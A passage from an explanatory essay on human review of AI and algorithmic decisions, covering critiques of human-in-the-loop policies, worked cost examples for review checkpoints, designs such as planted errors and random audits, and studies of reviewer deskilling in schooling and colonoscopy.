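Green, one of the researchers who tested how online workers use risk scores, argues that these policies have two flaws. They rely on people to oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people can't do this well. They also make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because officials believe a person will catch the mistakes. Vendors can then avoid responsibility for the harm by saying that an official made the final decision, while agency officials can blame the score.

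The evidence from courts and clinics supports a weaker version of the first criticism. Most judges in one large city made worse decisions by overriding the score, but about 10% made better ones. Kidney specialists adopted about half of an AI's useful corrections and almost none of its errors. Green also describes child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who caught many of an algorithm's mistakes. People can therefore sometimes catch these mistakes, but a legislator cannot assume that they will.

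The second criticism is harder to test because it concerns what agencies would have done without the promise of oversight. Albright offers some indirect support, suggesting that bail judges expect less blame for a release if a formula recommended it. If this is right, a score can make judges feel less responsible for their decisions.

Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that its planned human oversight works. The agency would have to run experiments on how people use the algorithm before adopting it, and monitor their overrides afterwards. The public would have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead.

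This would be slow and expensive, especially for a small agency. It would also hold the algorithm to a stricter standard than the officials it assists, since nobody requires an agency to prove that its unaided staff decide well. If they decide badly, a long approval process prolongs the harm. But the agency controls the data and chooses the system, so it can find out whether the oversight works much more easily than the people affected by its decisions can.

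### What a human reviewer can add

Average accuracy doesn't capture several reasons for involving a person. One is that some errors are far worse than others. An AI that processes insurance claims might be right 99% of the time but occasionally reject a claim for urgent surgery because of a misread form. A person might notice that error at once, and preventing it could matter more than avoiding many small mistakes.

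An AI trained on past cases may become less accurate, but no less confident, when a hospital buys new scanners or a law changes. Google's mammography system, for example, needed a new threshold at new sites. People who handle the cases every day may be the first to notice a problem, but only if they still look at the cases closely.

A reviewer may know facts that the AI does not have. Paul Meehl, who championed statistical prediction, gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the movies tonight. Anyone who has just heard that the professor broke a leg should ignore the formula. But people often give weight to facts that don't help predict the outcome. The weaker bail judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number, although this was a weak predictor of risk. An organization could ask reviewers to record the fact behind each override,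 then check which facts lead to better decisions.

Other disagreements are about values, which no prediction can settle. A score may correctly estimate that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court. If the only aim of bail is to prevent that, bail is the better choice only if an unnecessary bail order is less than a quarter as bad as a mistaken release. Someone has to make that comparison, and people disagree about it. If each judge makes it separately, a defendant's freedom depends on who is on duty. A legislature or court could instead set one public threshold for everyone and leave judges to decide the cases it did not foresee.

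People also have an interest in being heard by someone who can change the decision, even if the decision stays the same. An employee who approves hundreds of cases an hour can't give them that hearing. A review held at the person's request might, and it could also make the reviewer more useful. A reviewer who corrects 30% of wrong answers and changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones would lower an AI's accuracy from 99% to about 94%. But if the AI were wrong in 20% of the cases that people contest, the same reviewer would raise accuracy on those cases from 80% to 82%.

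Appeals can't replace every other check, however, because people contest only the errors that they know about and that hurt them. A defendant released by mistake won't appeal, and a patient whose cancer the AI missed doesn't know there is anything to contest.

### When lower accuracy is worth it

A checkpoint can reduce accuracy and still prevent harm. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Ten of these errors are serious and cause 100 units of harm each, while the other 90 are minor and cause 1 unit each, for a total of 1,090. A reviewer then checks every decision and corrects five of the serious errors and none of the minor ones, but also changes 2% of the correct decisions, 198 in all, to wrong ones that cause 1 unit of harm each. The number of errors rises from 100 to 293, but total harm falls from 1,090 units to 788.

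| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100 | 99% | 1,090 |
| Reviewer catches five costly errors | 293 | 97.1% | 788 |
| Reviewer catches one costly error | 297 | 97.0% | 1,188 |
| Reviewer sees only 1,000 high-stakes decisions and catches five costly errors | about 115 | 98.9% | about 610 |

If the reviewer catches five of the ten costly errors, wrong decisions nearly triple but their total cost falls by more than a quarter. If the reviewer catches only one, the total cost is higher than without a reviewer. Accuracy is almost the same in both cases, so an organization that tracks only accuracy can't tell a useful checkpoint from a harmful one. The reviewer has to catch at least two costly errors to outweigh the cost of the 198 spoiled decisions.

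These results also depend on the spoiled decisions doing little harm. If four of the 198 each caused 100 units of harm instead of 1, the total would rise from 788 to 1,184, and the AI alone would have done less harm. This could easily happen in medicine, where a doctor who wrongly rejects an AI's warning may miss a cancer.

Reviewing also takes time. Checking all 10,000 decisions saves 302 units, or about 0.03 units per check. The last row of the table shows the results if the organization can tell in advance which 1,000 decisions could go badly wrong, perhaps because they involve large sums or urgent care. The reviewer catches the same five errors but spoils only about 20 right decisions, and each check saves 0.48 units, 16 times as much. The fact-checking experiments selected cases for automation by the AI's confidence. When some errors do this much more harm than others, an organization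 should also consider what is at stake in each case.

### Ways to arrange the review

At the usual checkpoint, a person sees the AI's answer and approves or changes it. Nearly all the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected in 2024 worked this way, so the average loss they found is mainly evidence about this arrangement. An organization that asks a person to approve every case is therefore using the arrangement with the most evidence against it, at least when the AI performs better than the person.

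The reviewer could instead judge each case before seeing the AI's answer. This takes as much human work as having no AI, and the medical trials don't show that it leads to better final decisions than seeing the AI's answer from the start. But it gives the organization a record of the person's answer, the AI's answer and the final decision in every case. Once the organization knows the right answers, it can compare all three without running a separate experiment. However, the person's first answers may be worse than answers given with no AI involved, as they were in the kidney trial.

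Answering first is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. Other forms make people wait for the advice or ask for it. Green cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with showing people the AI's advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Busy staff might look for ways around these designs. Cognitive forcing may also increase underreliance.

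An organization can also let the AI decide and have experts audit a random sample. This takes little expert time and gives a good estimate of ordinary accuracy, but it finds few rare errors. In the example above, a random audit of 300 of the AI's 10,000 decisions would have about a 26% chance of including any of the ten costly errors. An audit usually comes too late to prevent harm, so it suits decisions that the organization can reverse. If there is a reviewer, experts could check all 203 overrides in the example with less effort than auditing 300 decisions. They would learn how many overrides were right, but not how many errors the reviewer had approved.

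An organization can test whether its reviewers catch the AI's errors by planting some, as in the EduPanel study. It inserts cases with deliberately wrong AI answers, counts how many the reviewers catch, and removes the cases before anyone acts on them.

Planting errors also solves the problem of small samples. If a reviewer catches five of ten real costly errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 19% to 81%. The reviewer in the example must catch 19.8% to break even, so ten errors are not quite enough to show that the review is worthwhile. If the reviewer catches 50 of 100 planted errors, the interval narrows to about 40% to 60%.

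Planted errors have to resemble the real ones, which is hard if nobody knows how the AI will fail next. Planting also makes errors more common, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets appear more often. An organization that plants errors only during a short test will therefore probably overestimate the share its reviewers catch the rest of the time. Planting them all year should give a more realistic estimate and may also keep reviewers more alert.

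### Requiring a reviewer and testing the arrangement

An agency can appoint a trained reviewer with full power to override an AI without knowing whether this improves its decisions. To find out, it has to test the AI, the reviewer, the interface and the time allowed for each case together. The Swedish mammography trial did this by comparing cancers and recalls under two complete ways of screening.

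The agency should compare the checkpoint with realistic alternatives, which for most checkpoints are the AI alone, people alone, and perhaps a version in which people review fewer cases. If the law doesn't allow the AI to decide alone, the agency can still compare different ways to arrange the review. It should also weigh errors by how serious they are, for the reasons given above.

Such tests must be very large when errors are rare. With the costs in the example, a trial that randomly assigned decisions to the AI alone or to the reviewer who catches half of the costly errors would need about 130,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the saving. Recording both the AI's answer and the final decision in each case is much easier, because the two differ only where the reviewer stepped in. This design would need about 43,000 decisions, and experts would have to check only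 the 880 or so overrides.

Human reviewers' decisions cannot always be checked directly. Courts never learn how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so they need less direct methods, such as comparing strict and lenient judges.

A test result can also go out of date when the organization updates its AI. The ChatBench workers hardly changed their behavior when they had a stronger model. An agency could therefore have good evidence for a checkpoint, install a better model, and find that its reviewers now do more harm than good. It would need to repeat at least part of the test after each major update. Planting errors makes this easier because the agency doesn't have to wait for real ones.

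### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Reviewers who rely on an AI for years may also become less able to notice when it is wrong, and new staff may never learn how. Experiments with students and online workers give some reason to worry. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students. Those who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better on mathematics practice than those who couldn't, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version of the AI designed as a tutor did less harm.

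Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect within minutes. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. Some participants could ask GPT-5, which had the solution to each problem ready, for help with a series of problems. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

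| Test without AI | Solved by people who had used AI | Solved by the control group | Skipped by people who had used AI | Skipped by the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point difference in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test taken without AI, and the difference shrank to 6 points. That difference was still significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

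The way people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access reported that they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. However, the experiment did not randomly assign people to these uses, and more able people may have chosen to use the AI less. Participants who had access but didn't use it solved 89%, much more than the control group, although both had worked without help.

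Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes with the AI, so their results don't show whether the effect fades within an hour or grows over months. The control group had also just practiced on about a dozen fraction problems that the AI group could hand to the AI, so part of the difference may reflect missed practice rather than lost ability. This matters for checkpoints because missed practice is mainly a risk for trainees, whereas experienced reviewers already have the skill and could lose it.

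Evidence on experienced professionals comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years' experience, at four Polish centers that introduced an AI to point out growths. In the three months before the centers introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5).

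This observational study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. Something else may have changed between autumn and winter. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often men, but the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients may have differed in other ways, that it is unclear how some of them came to be examined without AI, and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. That time matters because a doctor who hurries will find fewer growths. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall, but they were rare enough that the study could have missed a decline.

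The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI, but a later Norwegian trial tested this and found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards, but the rise from 31.9% to 36.3% could be due to chance.

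The Norwegian trial weakens the case for a large effect but does not rule out a moderate one, since its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points. The trial also used a different AI and a different measure, and some of the less experienced doctors examined few patients in the last phase.

Even a fall as large as the Polish one, in which doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients, would not necessarily make a checkpoint useless. With a fall of that size, the reviewer in the cost example would catch four costly errors instead of five, and the cost would rise from 788 to 888, still below the AI's 1,090. A checkpoint whose benefits barely exceeded its cost would no longer be worthwhile after such a fall. Neither colonoscopy study measured how well doctors notice an AI's mistakes, which is a different skill from finding growths without AI.

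Having reviewers regularly work without the AI may not be enough to preserve their skills. After the AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of the colonoscopies in the study without it, because the centers switched it on or off according to the date. If the fall in their unaided performance was real and the AI caused it, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that researchers test cognitive forcing and AI explanations as remedies. Meanwhile, an organization that already schedules unaided work can at least use the results to check whether its reviewers are getting worse.
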